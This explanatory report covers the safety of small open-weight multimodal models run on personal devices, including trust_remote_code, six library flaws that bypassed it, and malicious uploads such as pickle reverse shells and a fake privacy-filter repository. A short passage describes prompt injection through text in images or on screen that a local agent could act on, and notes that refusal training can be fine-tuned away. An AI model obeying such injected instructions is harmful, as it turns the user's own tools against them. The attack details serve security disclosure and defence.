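# Safety and reliability of small open-weight multimodal models run on personal devices

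## What are small open-weight multimodal models, and what happens when one runs on your own machine?

A multimodal model is an AI model that accepts images, audio or video as well as text. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model responds. Small open-weight multimodal models now run without a remote server on edge devices, meaning phones, laptops, single-board computers and home graphics cards. People use them to read receipts and forms, answer questions about charts, describe scenes and transcribe speech.

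Microsoft's *Phi-4-multimodal-instruct* is one such model. It has 5.6 billion parameters, takes in text, images and audio, and answers in text. Microsoft trained it for 28 days on 512 data-centre graphics processors and released it in February 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. It is old by the standards of late 2026, but it is a good example because its loading instructions contain both of the settings often used to load models of this kind.

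Not all open-weight models have such permissive licences. Anyone can download the LFM3 models from the American company Liquid AI, but the licence excludes commercial use by companies with annual revenue of $10 million or more, according to ASCII's Japanese news report *スマホで動くローカルAIが進化、ツール操作で大型モデル超えも Liquid AI「LFM3」発表*.

### The parts of the model

Vision-language models take images and text and answer in text. Most have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, each a row of numbers that describes one region. A projector converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture's vectors and the user's words as a single sequence and produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

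Tether AI Research's *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), for example, has about 460 million parameters, of which 360 million are in its language model and the rest are in the encoder and a thin projector (Tether calls it a connector). Microsoft's design follows the same plan with more inputs. Its core is a text model, Phi-4-Mini-Instruct, to which Microsoft added encoders for vision and speech, and adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that adjust the core for each kind of input. Users of the earlier Phi models had to chain a speech recogniser to a text model, so the text model never received the background noise or the sound of a second speaker. A few designs drop the encoder. In the 12-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4*, simple linear layers pass raw image patches and audio straight into the language model.

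This layout affects safety in two ways. First, the picture and the user's request end up in one sequence, and nothing in the basic architecture marks the picture as data, so words inside a photograph can influence the answer much as typed words do. Second, the number of vectors per image is a design choice, and fewer vectors mean a faster answer from a coarser picture. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, the standard VisionPsy-Nano uses 1,088 vectors and its "Flash" version uses 64. Tether AI Research found that Flash kept about 99% of the overall benchmark score but lost noticeably more on reading text in images. Google DeepMind lets users choose a setting from 70 to 1,120 tokens per image and recommends the high ones for small print. Someone who photographs a contract at a low setting may get a fluent answer about clauses the model couldn't make out at that resolution.

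### From download to answer

The process starts at a model hub, a site where people upload and download models. Hugging Face is the largest. A model's page there offers the weights, configuration files that describe the network's shape, data for splitting text into tokens and, for some models, Python code. Users of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, usually download a compressed version in a format called GGUF. Tether AI Research's *VisionPsy Nano 460M GGUFs* explains that image input requires two files, one with the language model's weights and another with the image encoder and projector.

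Next, a runtime, the program that loads a model and computes its answers, builds the network and fills in the weights. Microsoft's sample code uses Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for downloading and running models. One setting in that code, `trust_remote_code=True`, lets the library run Python code supplied by the model's uploader. Another requests flash attention, which computes attention (the step in which a model weighs each token against the others) without storing the full table of attention scores.

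Not every model needs `trust_remote_code` or flash attention. Google DeepMind's code for Gemma 4 uses neither. OpenBMB's *MiniCPM-V-4.6*, a Chinese model sized for phones, loads without `trust_remote_code` in Transformers 5.7.0 or later, and OpenBMB offers flash attention as an option that saves time and memory. But the sample code for Tether AI Research's *VisionPsy Nano 460M Flash*, from July 2026, still sets `trust_remote_code=True`.

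The flash attention in Microsoft's instructions also needs an Nvidia card of the Ampere generation (2020) or later, and Microsoft tells owners of older cards to use the plain "eager" method instead. Microsoft tested the model on three cards, the A100, A6000 and H100, which are made for data centres and professional workstations, so running it on a gaming laptop is outside the tested range.

Once the model is in memory, each question goes through the same steps. A preprocessor resizes the image and cuts it into pieces. A chat template, which is a small program, turns the conversation into the exact text the model receives and marks where the image belongs. The encoder and projector convert the image pieces into input for the language model, which computes a probability for every possible next token. The runtime picks one token, appends it and repeats the process until the answer ends or reaches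 a limit, which is 1,000 tokens in Microsoft's script.

That script also downloads a sample photograph of a stop sign from a website and a sample recording from Wikimedia. The program therefore uses the network even though the computing is local, and a user who wants an offline program has to check for such requests.

### How small is small?

The memory that the weights need is a matter of multiplication:

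memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 16 bits, a usual precision for released weights, Phi-4-multimodal's 5.6 billion parameters take up 5.6 × 16 ÷ 8 = 11.2 GB. That nearly fills a 12 GB graphics card before the model processes any images. Quantization, or storing the parameters with fewer bits, reduces this to 5.6 GB at 8 bits and 2.8 GB at 4 bits, but it also reduces accuracy somewhat.

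These figures are minimums, because the runtime also needs memory for the conversation, the image and its own operation. Microsoft notes that higher resolution and more images use more memory. A phone typically gives a single app only a small share of its memory, as Tether AI Research points out, and has no separate memory for graphics.

The makers' own figures show how widely current models vary. The figures for VisionPsy2, Tether's successor to VisionPsy-Nano, come from the news summary in AiSeek's *VisionPsy2‑850M tops sub‑4 B VLMs with a 69.30 benchmark average* (2026). For MiniCPM-V 4.7, which OpenBMB released in October, the parameter counts come from 可杨's *面壁智能发布新一代端侧多模态大模型* (2026) and the phone measurements from IT之家's *面壁智能发布新一代端侧多模态大模型 MiniCPM-V 4.7，仅 3GB 内存可实现 13+ token/s 解码速度*. The fourth column is calculated with the formula above.

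| Model | Released | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Memory in use on a phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-multimodal | February 2025 | 5.6 billion | 2.8 GB | – |
| Gemma 4 E2B | April 2026 | 5.1 billion (2.3 billion "effective") | 2.6 GB | – |
| Gemma 4 E4B | April 2026 | 8 billion (4.5 billion "effective") | 4 GB | – |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | May 2026 | about 1.2 billion | 0.6 GB | – |
| MiniCPM-V 4.7 (larger version) | October 2026 | 35 billion (3 billion active per step) | 17.5 GB | about 3 GB |
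| LFM3-VL-2B | October 2026 | about 2 billion | 1 GB | – |
| VisionPsy2-850M | December 2026 | 0.85 billion | 0.4 GB | 1.2 GB |
| VisionPsy2-490M | December 2026 | 0.49 billion | 0.2 GB | 0.8 GB |

Tether measured 1.2 GB for the larger VisionPsy2 model on a Samsung Galaxy S26+. Its weights would take only 0.85 GB of that even at 8 bits, and the rest is overhead.

Unlike the other models here, MiniCPM-V 4.7 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its network contains many sub-networks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. On an iPhone 17 Pro Max it produces more than 13 tokens a second, roughly ten English words, in 3 GB of memory. Its 35 billion parameters would take 4.4 GB even at one bit each, so they cannot all be in memory at once. Most must stay in the phone's storage while the runtime loads experts as needed, which fits the maker's name for the technique, look-ahead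 expert scheduling.

A parameter count is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will fit on a device, and memory in use is a better measure of "small". For example, Google DeepMind's "effective" count for Gemma 4 leaves out the large token lookup table in each layer because the model only looks entries up in it, but these tables still take up space in the download. The number of active parameters is not enough to go by either. Google DeepMind's mixture-of-experts model activates 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters and runs almost as fast as a 4-billion-parameter model, but the company aims it at consumer graphics cards and workstations, not phones.

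*Mirage* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues, 2026) presents a very small vision model from Cactus Compute that describes scenes, finds objects and reads Latin-script text. It has 51.3 million parameters and takes up about 22 MB, less than many phone apps. On a Galaxy S26's AI chip, it processes an image in 74 milliseconds.

### What local running gives, and what it takes away

The usual arguments for running a model on the device are that images and documents stay with the user, the model works without a connection, and there is no fee per query. Privacy matters most for pictures people would hesitate to upload. Local Model Watch's *VisionPsy2* (2026) lists camera footage, screenshots and identity documents among the material Tether has in mind. In *Introducing LFM3* (2026), Liquid AI writes that "tokens are free", so dozens of agents (programs in which a model takes actions by itself) can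 run all day in the background. The user still pays for the hardware and electricity.

Privacy depends on the whole app, though, not just the model's weights. An app can run a model locally and still upload the user's photographs.

A company that hosts a model on its servers can filter requests and answers, watch for abuse across many accounts, fix a fault for everybody at once, and switch the model off. A downloaded model comes without these protections. Google DeepMind ran its safety tests of Gemma 4 without any filters, which is the right condition for judging a downloaded copy, and reports "minimal policy violations" at every model size, but gives no rate. Microsoft leaves filtering to app developers and advises them to check outputs for their own setting and add safety classifiers. OpenBMB disclaims liability for any problem arising from its models, including data security problems and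 misuse. In effect, the developer of a local app takes over the provider's safety work, and nobody does that work when a person runs the model directly.

Users are also responsible for updates. Microsoft's list of example packages includes Transformers 4.48.2, a version from early 2025, so anyone who copies that list in December 2026 installs library code almost two years old. No provider can change or retire a downloaded model that somebody's work depends on, but its maker also can't withdraw it from the people who have it if it is faulty. MiniCPM's makers put total downloads of the family at more than 70 million, according to IT之家's *面壁智能：截至 2026 年 11 月，MiniCPM 家族模型全球下载量超 7000 万次* (2026), and the downloaded copies would keep working even if the makers took down every download page.

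### Four kinds of harm

"Is it safe?" is really several questions, since the things that can go wrong differ in who gets hurt and in what would help.

Downloaded model files can harm the machine because they can contain program code as well as numbers. Code that runs while a model loads can usually do whatever the user's account can do, such as read documents or send them elsewhere. Even a file without code can do harm if the program that reads it has a flaw. These risks arise before the model answers anything, so they don't depend on how safe its answers are.

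These models can give wrong answers even when no one is attacking them. Microsoft warns that its model can fabricate content that sounds reasonable, that it may do worse on images containing text in languages other than English, and that its speech recognition works best for standard American accents. Small size makes errors more likely. On OmniDocBench, a test of reading documents, Google DeepMind scored the Gemma 4 models by how much editing their output would need to match the correct text. The smallest model, the phone-sized E2B, scored 0.290 and the largest scored 0.131, so E2B's output needed more than twice as much editing. Small models can also get stuck in "doom loops", repeating a phrase until they hit the length limit, which a user would notice at once. When Tether AI Research tested for these loops on 395 difficult prompts, its own model had one and a similar-sized rival had six.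 Those counts are small, but ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks cannot detect this failure because their answers are too short.

A third kind of harm comes from hostile content that the user supplies in good faith. In this attack, called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a picture or document, and the model follows them when the user asks for a summary. The damage depends on what the model is connected to. A captioning app can produce a false caption, whereas an agent can carry out the instructions. Local Model Watch reports that Tether imagines VisionPsy2 providing the vision for a local agent that reads the screen and operates its buttons. Any text on the screen could then carry an instruction.

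In misuse, the user harms other people. Microsoft lists fraud, spam and malware production as possibilities. A hosting company can close an abuser's account, but nobody can cut off a copy on a private laptop. The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse, which the user can also change. Liquid AI advertises that a single graphics card is enough to retrain any LFM3 model for a specialized task, and the same equipment would be enough to remove the refusals.

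These kinds can overlap, as when a hostile image leads an agent to delete the user's files, but their remedies overlap much less. A filter on the model's answers cannot stop code that runs when the model is loaded, and a locked-down environment that limits what such code can do will not correct a misread dose on a medicine label.

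## What does trust_remote_code allow, and is a model safe to load with it off?

The `trust_remote_code` setting lets a library run the uploader's Python code and is off by default. Leaving it off is a good habit, but it has not reliably blocked the uploader's code. In 2026 researchers published six flaws in Hugging Face's libraries that bypassed the setting. Five could let the code run with the setting off, and the sixth let it reach the disk without running. Hugging Face has fixed all six, so whether a model is safe to load with the setting off depends on the user's library versions.

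### From the loading call to the uploader's code

Loading a model with Transformers takes one line of Python. The user calls a function named `from_pretrained` and gives it the name of a repository, the folder on a model hub that holds one model's files. The library then works through four steps, which Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes:

1. It downloads `config.json`, a text file of settings such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary.
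2. It uses that file to pick a model class, the piece of Python that defines the model's layers and the arithmetic inside each one.
3. It builds a model from the class and the settings, with random numbers in place of weights.
4. It loads the trained weights into that model.

The uploader writes `config.json` and so decides what happens at the second step. If the file names a model type that Transformers already supports, the class comes from the library on the user's machine, and the repository contributes only settings and numbers. Otherwise the uploader has to supply the class too. According to Hugging Face's *Customizing models*, the uploader does this by adding two Python files to the repository, one for the configuration and one for the model, and an `auto_map` entry in `config.json` that shows which class handles which task.

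When a model needs the uploader's code and `trust_remote_code` is off, Transformers asks for consent or stops with an error. With it on, the library downloads the uploader's Python files and imports them. Importing a Python file runs its statements, so the code runs before the model has loaded. The file has to define the model's layers, but it can also contain any other code. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* that this code has the same privileges as any other Python program on the machine. It can steal saved passwords or install other software, then load a model that works normally.

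Agreeing to run remote code can also allow code that the user has never read. Unless the user names a fixed version, `from_pretrained` fetches whatever is on the repository's "main" branch, according to Hugging Face's reference documentation. An uploader who turns hostile, or someone who hijacks an honest uploader's account, can therefore change the code after the user has checked it. Siddiq and colleagues list account hijacking as one of three threats, along with hostile copies of popular models and tampering with files in transit. Hugging Face's verified badges don't protect against this, because they confirm an organisation's identity and not that anyone has audited its code.

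### Why new models need their own code, and when they stop needing it

Early neural networks consisted of standard layers, so a list of settings was enough to describe one. Newer designs often include parts that no library contains, such as an unusual attention mechanism or a new way of preparing the input. Without the uploader's code, every user would have to write those parts from a description.

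OpenBMB built MiniCPM-V 4.5, the 2025 predecessor of the phone-sized MiniCPM-V 4.6, from an existing language model and an existing image model. It added a component called the 3D-Resampler, which packs six video frames into 64 tokens. A configuration file can specify how many layers a model has, but it can't describe a component that the library has never had. The sample code in OpenBMB's *MiniCPM-V-4_5* therefore sets `trust_remote_code=True` for both the model and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

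A model no longer needs `trust_remote_code` once its code is part of Transformers. Developers submit the code, Hugging Face's maintainers review it, and it goes out to everyone in the next release. The model's `config.json` can then name a class that users already have. MiniCPM-V 4.6 has been supported this way since Transformers 5.7.0. Users still run someone else's code, but it has been reviewed and is the same for everyone on the same release.

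How long a model waits depends on those reviewers. Outside developers and researchers contribute many of the library's models, according to Hugging Face's *Legacy model contribution*. In *Contribute to 🤗 Transformers*, the maintainers write that code agents are overwhelming them with proposed changes and that their ability to review is the bottleneck. They ask first-time contributors not to use agents for now. This backlog probably lengthens the period in which a new model works only with `trust_remote_code` on, and people who try models in the week of release will need the setting most often.

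Published instructions also lag behind the software. vLLM, a popular runtime for serving models on graphics cards, has a recipe for MiniCPM-V 4.6 called *openbmb/MiniCPM-V-4.6*. The recipe requires Transformers 5.7.0, which has the model built in, and vLLM 0.22.0, which also supports it. Its basic command still passes `--trust-remote-code`, although OpenBMB's own vLLM command for the model doesn't.

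So a published command that includes the setting is weak evidence that the model needs it. A user can check by leaving it off and seeing whether loading fails. A user who copies it unnecessarily agrees in advance to trust any Python file added to the repository later.

### What is in the code that people upload

Siddiq and colleagues were the first to count this code on a large scale, across five hubs. They counted a repository if it had the hub's "custom code" tag or contained a Python file with a name that loaders look for, such as one beginning with `modeling_`. They counted every repository on OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library. They then used Bandit, a program that checks Python code without running it, to search for risky patterns.

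| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Share | Of those, flagged by Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 | 1.74% | 7.70% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 | 3.20% | 31.92% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 | 4.65% | 6.73% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% | 75.00% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% | 46.15% |

Only a small share of Hugging Face repositories use trust_remote_code, but that is still tens of thousands of repositories whose authors can run code on the machines of people who enable it. The share probably understates how often people encounter the setting, because a major release leads to thousands of compressed and retrained copies, which increase the total number of repositories without adding new designs.

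Loading a model doesn't run all the Python in its repository, so the researchers traced which files the loading process can reach and searched only those for weaknesses, cutting 128,487 files to 67,009. This makes their results more relevant than scanning every file would, but the tracing may miss some code because Python programs can choose what to run while they are running.

Most of what Bandit found was minor. On Hugging Face, 78% of its roughly 95,000 findings were `assert` statements, which stop a program when a condition is false and seldom matter for security. The most common high-severity finding came up only 56 times. A more telling finding, of medium severity, was that the code downloads more files from the hub in 3,803 places in a way that Bandit rates as unsafe. The researchers class this group of weaknesses as downloads without an integrity check. In those cases, reading the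 uploader's code does not show everything that will be downloaded.

Two other programs, Semgrep and CodeQL, mostly flagged different problems. Semgrep flagged 4.60% of the Hugging Face repositories, mostly for reading pickle files. Pickle is an old Python storage format that can run code when a program opens it. The uploader can already run any code, so this weakness adds little to their power, but it can let a third party in through a file that the uploader's code trusts. CodeQL flagged 5.16%, and more than 98% of its alerts concerned the way code compares secrets. Siddiq and colleagues take those alerts as a sign of poor security habits. Many are probably false alarms, because "token", a common name for a password-like secret in security software, also appears throughout language-model code. The same confusion may explain why "hard-coded password" was Bandit's second most common category.

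To look for malicious code rather than careless code, the team used YARA, a program that compares files with known malware signatures. It found matches in 6.98% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 82.5% of the matches were to a signature for a 3D-drawing file format. The next most common were signs that a program checks whether it is running in a virtual machine, a simulated computer. Malware does this to hide from analysts, but legitimate software does it too. The researchers treat the matches as hints, not clear evidence of malware, in their results, but call them malicious code in their conclusion, which the results don't support.

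The team also ran four scanners of the kind hubs use: ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit. None of them found anything in the code that runs at loading, because they mainly check weight files for hidden programs and do little to check the Python source next to them. A clean scan on a model's page is therefore much stronger evidence about the weights than about the code that `trust_remote_code` lets in. As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs with documented automatic scanning of uploads. OpenMMLab relied on maintainers who read each contribution, and the other three documented neither practice. When a model loaded, no hub confined its code to a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can access.

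These findings don't show how many uploaders intended harm, which would take evidence about particular attacks. This kind of analysis finds sloppy code more easily than hostile code, because an honest program can also contain a line that reads a file and sends it to a server.

Users' misunderstandings of `trust_remote_code` are part of the risk. The researchers read 612 relevant posts from GitHub, Stack Overflow and Hugging Face's forums. Many users thought the setting only lets the library load a model's metadata, when it actually lets the library run the uploader's code. Others confused it with choosing a model version and assumed that doing one made the other unnecessary. Some expected it to behave the same way in every library. People who did understand it sometimes refused to use it and copied or patched the model's files by hand, which left them with code that nobody else maintains.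 The first misunderstanding is the most dangerous because it can lead users to run a stranger's code without realizing they agreed to it.

### How one line of settings ran code with the setting off

For about six months, a model could run its uploader's code for one group of Transformers users even with `trust_remote_code` off. Security guides have long advised people to leave the setting off, and some companies forbid turning it on, in the belief that this stops a model from running its uploader's code.

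The flaw is publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-4372. *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, by Pluto Security, the company that discovered it, explains how several ordinary parts of the library combined to cause it. When Transformers read `config.json`, it copied nearly every field into its own settings, including fields meant only for internal use. One of these, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selects the routine that computes the model's attention step. Since March 2025, Transformers had also been able to download such routines, which Hugging Face calls kernels, from the Hugging Face hub. If the field's value had the form of an account name and a repository name, the library treated it as the address of a kernel, then downloaded and imported the package without asking for confirmation or showing a warning.

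An attacker could therefore publish an ordinary-looking model with one extra line in its settings file and keep the harmful code in a different repository. A search for Python in the model's own files would have found none. The user's `trust_remote_code` setting made no difference because the kernel loader never checked it.

Transformers already had partial protection. When it read a settings file, it replaced the public version of this field with the user's own choice, and when it wrote one, it removed the internal version. But it did not remove the internal version when reading a file, so a downloaded file could still set it. Pluto Security recommends searching old downloads for the field's name, because its presence in a `config.json` from the hub is a warning sign.

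The published accounts disagree about who was at risk. NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists every version of Transformers before 5.3.0. Pluto Security lists only 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only if the user had also installed the optional `kernels` package. Pluto Security's range is more convincing because Pluto Security identifies the change, released on 29 August 2025, that made the attack possible. NVD's range is still a safe guide for deciding whether to upgrade.

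Download counts overstate how many users were exposed. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions before the fix, but the `kernels` package had about 1.7 million downloads over the same period. The attack could work only on machines that had both packages, and only if someone loaded a malicious model. Downloads also exceed users because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly.

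Pluto Security argues that the extra requirement concentrated the risk instead of reducing it. The `kernels` package comes with Hugging Face's reference Docker images and with the installation option that adds every extra, so it tends to be on company servers that hold valuable credentials. This is plausible, but Pluto Security also describes the package as standard in every setup that uses a graphics card, which is hard to reconcile with its own download figures. The requirement does help home users, because a plain installation of Transformers doesn't include `kernels`.

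Hugging Face released the fix in version 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026, within ten days of the report. The library now ignores the dangerous internal fields in a settings file. It also refuses to load kernels from outside Hugging Face's "kernels-community" account unless the user has turned on `trust_remote_code`. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted fields, since a list of forbidden ones protects only against dangers its authors anticipated. That is a good objection, although the restriction on kernels would still apply if the list missed another route to the kernel loader.

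The release notes for the fixed version mentioned a security problem in one line among routine repairs, and the official vulnerability entry appeared on 24 May, 81 days after the fix. Nearly three months after the release, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of Transformers downloads, or seven to eight million a week.

### Other ways around the setting

LightGlue, a small vision model that matches points between photographs, loads a second model. According to the bug report in Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5241 python-transformers* (2026), Transformers took the value of `trust_remote_code` for that second model from the downloaded `config.json`. An uploader could therefore set it to true and run their own Python code even if the user had set it to false. Users could not reliably protect themselves by avoiding LightGlue, because the general-purpose loading function chooses the model type from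 the same file, which the uploader writes.

Official severity scores for this flaw vary. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5241* gives it 7.7 out of 10 and lists NVD's score as 9.6, while *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it 8.0. Red Hat and NVD differ mainly in how hard they judge the attack to be. The official range of affected versions covers every version before the fix, but Red Hat notes that LightGlue arrived only in version 4.53.0. The NVD entry for the kernel flaw contains the same sort of overstatement.

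Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, is separate from Transformers but uses the same hub and the same `trust_remote_code` setting. Its failures are the easiest to follow. Zaban and Shani (2026) traced them in *FaceHugger* to the way the library split its work. One function downloaded the files, read the configuration and stopped if it found custom code that the user had not agreed to run. The next stage read the files again from disk, independently checked for custom code, and imported any it found without checking for the user's consent. An attacker therefore needed only a case in which the second stage detected code that the first function had missed.

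There have been several such cases. In CVE-2026-44827, the two stages worked out the name of the custom code file in different ways, so a file with one particular name escaped the check and ran anyway. In CVE-2026-45804, the library fetched the configuration and the rest of the repository in separate requests, each of which took the newest version available. An uploader who changed the repository between the requests could pass the check with a harmless configuration and then deliver a harmful one.

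Zaban and Shani put that gap at about 0.3 seconds, far too short to target a chosen person. They argue that the owner of a popular repository could switch versions back and forth and catch some fraction of those who download it. The statistical argument is sound, but this is a weaker threat than the others. GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) records a demonstration of the flaw but no real attack.

CVE-2026-44513 covers three more ways around the check. If a user took the model from one repository and its custom code from another, the library looked for the code in the wrong repository's file list, so it did not block the code. The other two arose when a user loaded a model from a folder on disk. The library had nothing to download, so it skipped the downloading function, which contained the check. This matters to people who run models locally, because saving a model to disk first is a normal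 way to work offline. The maintainers advised users who could not yet update to look through such folders for unexpected Python files, The Hacker News reported.

The mildest of the six flaws involves repositories that include their own Python code for generating text. Affected versions of Transformers copied that file to a folder on the user's disk before asking whether the user wanted to trust it. If the user declined, the file did not run, but it stayed on the disk. CERT/CC, a centre in Pittsburgh that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published the problem on 1 September 2026 as note VU#456290, *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent*. Its catalogue number is CVE-2026-80047. CERT/CC warned that the library might run the leftover file during a later, trusted load.

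Hugging Face confirmed the fault but rejected that warning. In its reply, which CERT/CC added to the revised note of 24 September, the company explains that two repositories can't share a folder path because the path contains the 40-character identifier of the exact version the file came from. It invited anyone with a working demonstration to send it in.

Hugging Face also disputes the severity, rating the flaw 4.3. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated it 7.8, with a complete loss of confidentiality and control. Hugging Face's rating is better supported, because a rating of total compromise assumes that the code runs, and according to the note it didn't. OSV's *CVE-2026-80047* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, still listed the 7.8 at the end of October. The revised note also corrected the affected versions from 4.49.0–5.8.1 to 4.57.0–5.16.1. Hugging Face explains that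 earlier versions with this feature asked for consent before fetching the file, while 4.57.0 fetched it first.

### Where the check went wrong

In each case, one part of the program decided whether to trust the uploader and another brought in the code, and something else happened in between.

| Flaw | Library | What separated the check from the code | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers | The kernel loader had no check | 5.3.0 |
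| CVE-2026-5241 | Transformers | The check used the uploader's answer | 5.5.0 |
| CVE-2026-44827 | Diffusers | The check and the loader looked for different file names | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | Diffusers | The files could change between the check and the load | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers | Some loading routes bypassed or misdirected the check | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-80047 | Transformers | The library saved the file before the check | 5.17.0 |

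LightGlue fits this pattern least well. The check did run at load time, but it used the wrong value because the user's setting did not reach the inner model.

This sort of fault is easy to introduce because a fast-growing library keeps gaining new ways to load things, such as kernels, models inside other models and custom text generation, and the author of each one has to remember to check the setting. In Diffusers, according to the advisory reproduced in Fluid Attacks' *Remote command execution In diffusers*, the fault arose because the `trust_remote_code` check was inside the downloading function. Version 0.38.0, released at the end of April 2026, moved the check to the point where the library imports custom code, so every way of loading that code now has to pass it, including any added later.

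The repairs to Transformers have been more piecemeal. Besides those in the table, SemanticDiff's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`* records a change that closed a similar gap. Before it, custom text-generation code from a folder on the user's disk ran without `trust_remote_code` turned on.

Pluto Security compares its discovery with CVE-2025-32434, a flaw in PyTorch, the software on which Hugging Face's Transformers runs. Researchers disclosed in April 2025 that a specially made weight file could run code even when opened in PyTorch's safe mode. Pluto Security concludes that people should treat any function that loads a model as one that might run code, whatever its safety options, and should enforce restrictions outside the library, for example by loading models in an isolated environment. That is a reasonable precaution for models from unfamiliar uploaders,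 since two major libraries failed in the same way within a year of each other.

A related weakness affects people who turn the setting on. Zaban and Shani found that Transformers could check the configuration from one version of a repository and then fetch the code from a newer one, if the uploader changed the repository in between. The library prints a warning about the new file but runs it anyway. Zaban and Shani published in July 2026, after Hugging Face's security team had acknowledged the problem, and they don't name a version that fixes it.

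People who leave the setting off get the fixes for all six flaws with Transformers 5.17.0 and Diffusers 0.38.0, or later versions. The remaining danger is mostly in old installations, which model pages encourage by listing the exact versions their makers used. Transformers 4.57, for instance, has all three of the Transformers flaws in the table, although the kernel flaw also needs the `kernels` package. Microsoft's list for Phi-4-multimodal gives version 4.48.2, which predates the faulty code in all three, but people who follow that list don't benefit because they load the model with `trust_remote_code` on.

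## Which attacks have reached people who download models?

In the malicious uploads that researchers documented on model hubs in 2026, the attack took effect when someone opened a weight file in an unsafe format, ran a script from the repository, turned on the `trust_remote_code` setting, or pasted a command that the model had printed. Attackers have mostly not needed to bypass that setting. Researchers have good counts of how often people downloaded these files but almost none of how many machines the attackers took over.

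### What each file format can hold

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. Some instructions import a Python function by name and call it with given values, and Python follows them in order as it opens the file. Normal model files use these calls to rebuild tables of numbers, but an attacker can name a function that runs system commands, and the commands run before anything checks whether the file contains a model. PyTorch weight files ending in `.bin`, `.pt` or `.pth` usually contain pickle data. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has opened them by default in a restricted mode that permits only a short list of functions, but many older installations and other programs open them without this restriction.

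Hugging Face created safetensors to remove this risk. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each tensor (a block of numbers), and the rest of the file is the numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so a loader has nothing to run. As Düzgün (2026) points out in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, the loader also rejects a file unless the listed tensors exactly fill the space after the header, so an attacker can't attach a program to the end.

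A GGUF file, the format llama.cpp uses, contains a header, a table of metadata and a table of tensors, followed by the weights. The metadata includes the tokenizer's data and usually the chat template, which is written in a templating language called Jinja. llama.cpp and similar C++ runtimes run the template in a restricted engine without Python, so it can't reach the operating system from there, but it can still change the text that the model receives. A Python wrapper for llama.cpp ran templates without such restrictions until 2024, so a template could run code through it (CVE-2024-34359). Runtimes read only the parts of the file that the header points to, so they don't read anything after the last tensor.

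| | Pickle | Safetensors | GGUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects | Numbers and a header | Numbers, tokenizer data, settings, chat template |
| Can opening it run the uploader's code? | Yes, by design | No | No, unless the runtime has a flaw |
| Room for a hidden program | Anywhere | None after the weights | After the last tensor |
| Chat template | In a separate file | In a separate file | Inside the file |

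A safetensors model file is safer, but its repository may also contain Python code and a template, which the safetensors loader doesn't process.

### Pickle files and fake releases

Pickle attacks on Hugging Face go back at least to early 2024. JFrog, a software security company, found roughly 100 uploads that did something hidden when loaded, according to HITB (2024). Most looked like harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users, but JFrog judged 10 "truly malicious". In 2025 researchers found more models that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider type commands on the victim's computer, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*.

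The method was still in use in 2026. On 27 March someone uploaded a pickle file disguised as Qwen2, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* reports that no scanner flagged the file, and that a researcher found it three days later, after 108 downloads, and Hugging Face removed it. In May scanners did flag another pickle upload, whose code searched the machine for sensitive files and opened connections to outside servers. Hugging Face had marked it unsafe, but anyone could still download it when Ali (2026) reported it in *Malicious ML Model Report*.

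The best-known case of the year relied on a script rather than a pickle file. The repository `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` copied the page of OpenAI's genuine Privacy Filter almost word for word and added an instruction to download the repository and run the script. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the script printed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could change the attack without editing the repository. On Windows, the command led to a program that sought administrator rights, exempted itself from Microsoft's antivirus and installed an infostealer, malware that copies saved passwords, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other secrets. On Linux and macOS, the command failed silently.

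The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 recorded downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks those numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two machine-made patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. The download count is therefore better evidence of how easily an attacker can get onto the trending list than of how many people the attack reached, and HiddenLayer gives no count of infected machines. Pluto Security nevertheless cited the 244,000 downloads as proof of how far a clumsy trick can spread when it presented its own discovery later that month.

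HiddenLayer also tied the attack to six repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April and that contained almost the same script. They were labelled as compressed or modified versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma models, several of them in GGUF. People who run models at home look for these files.

### The Qwen2 copies that mined cryptocurrency
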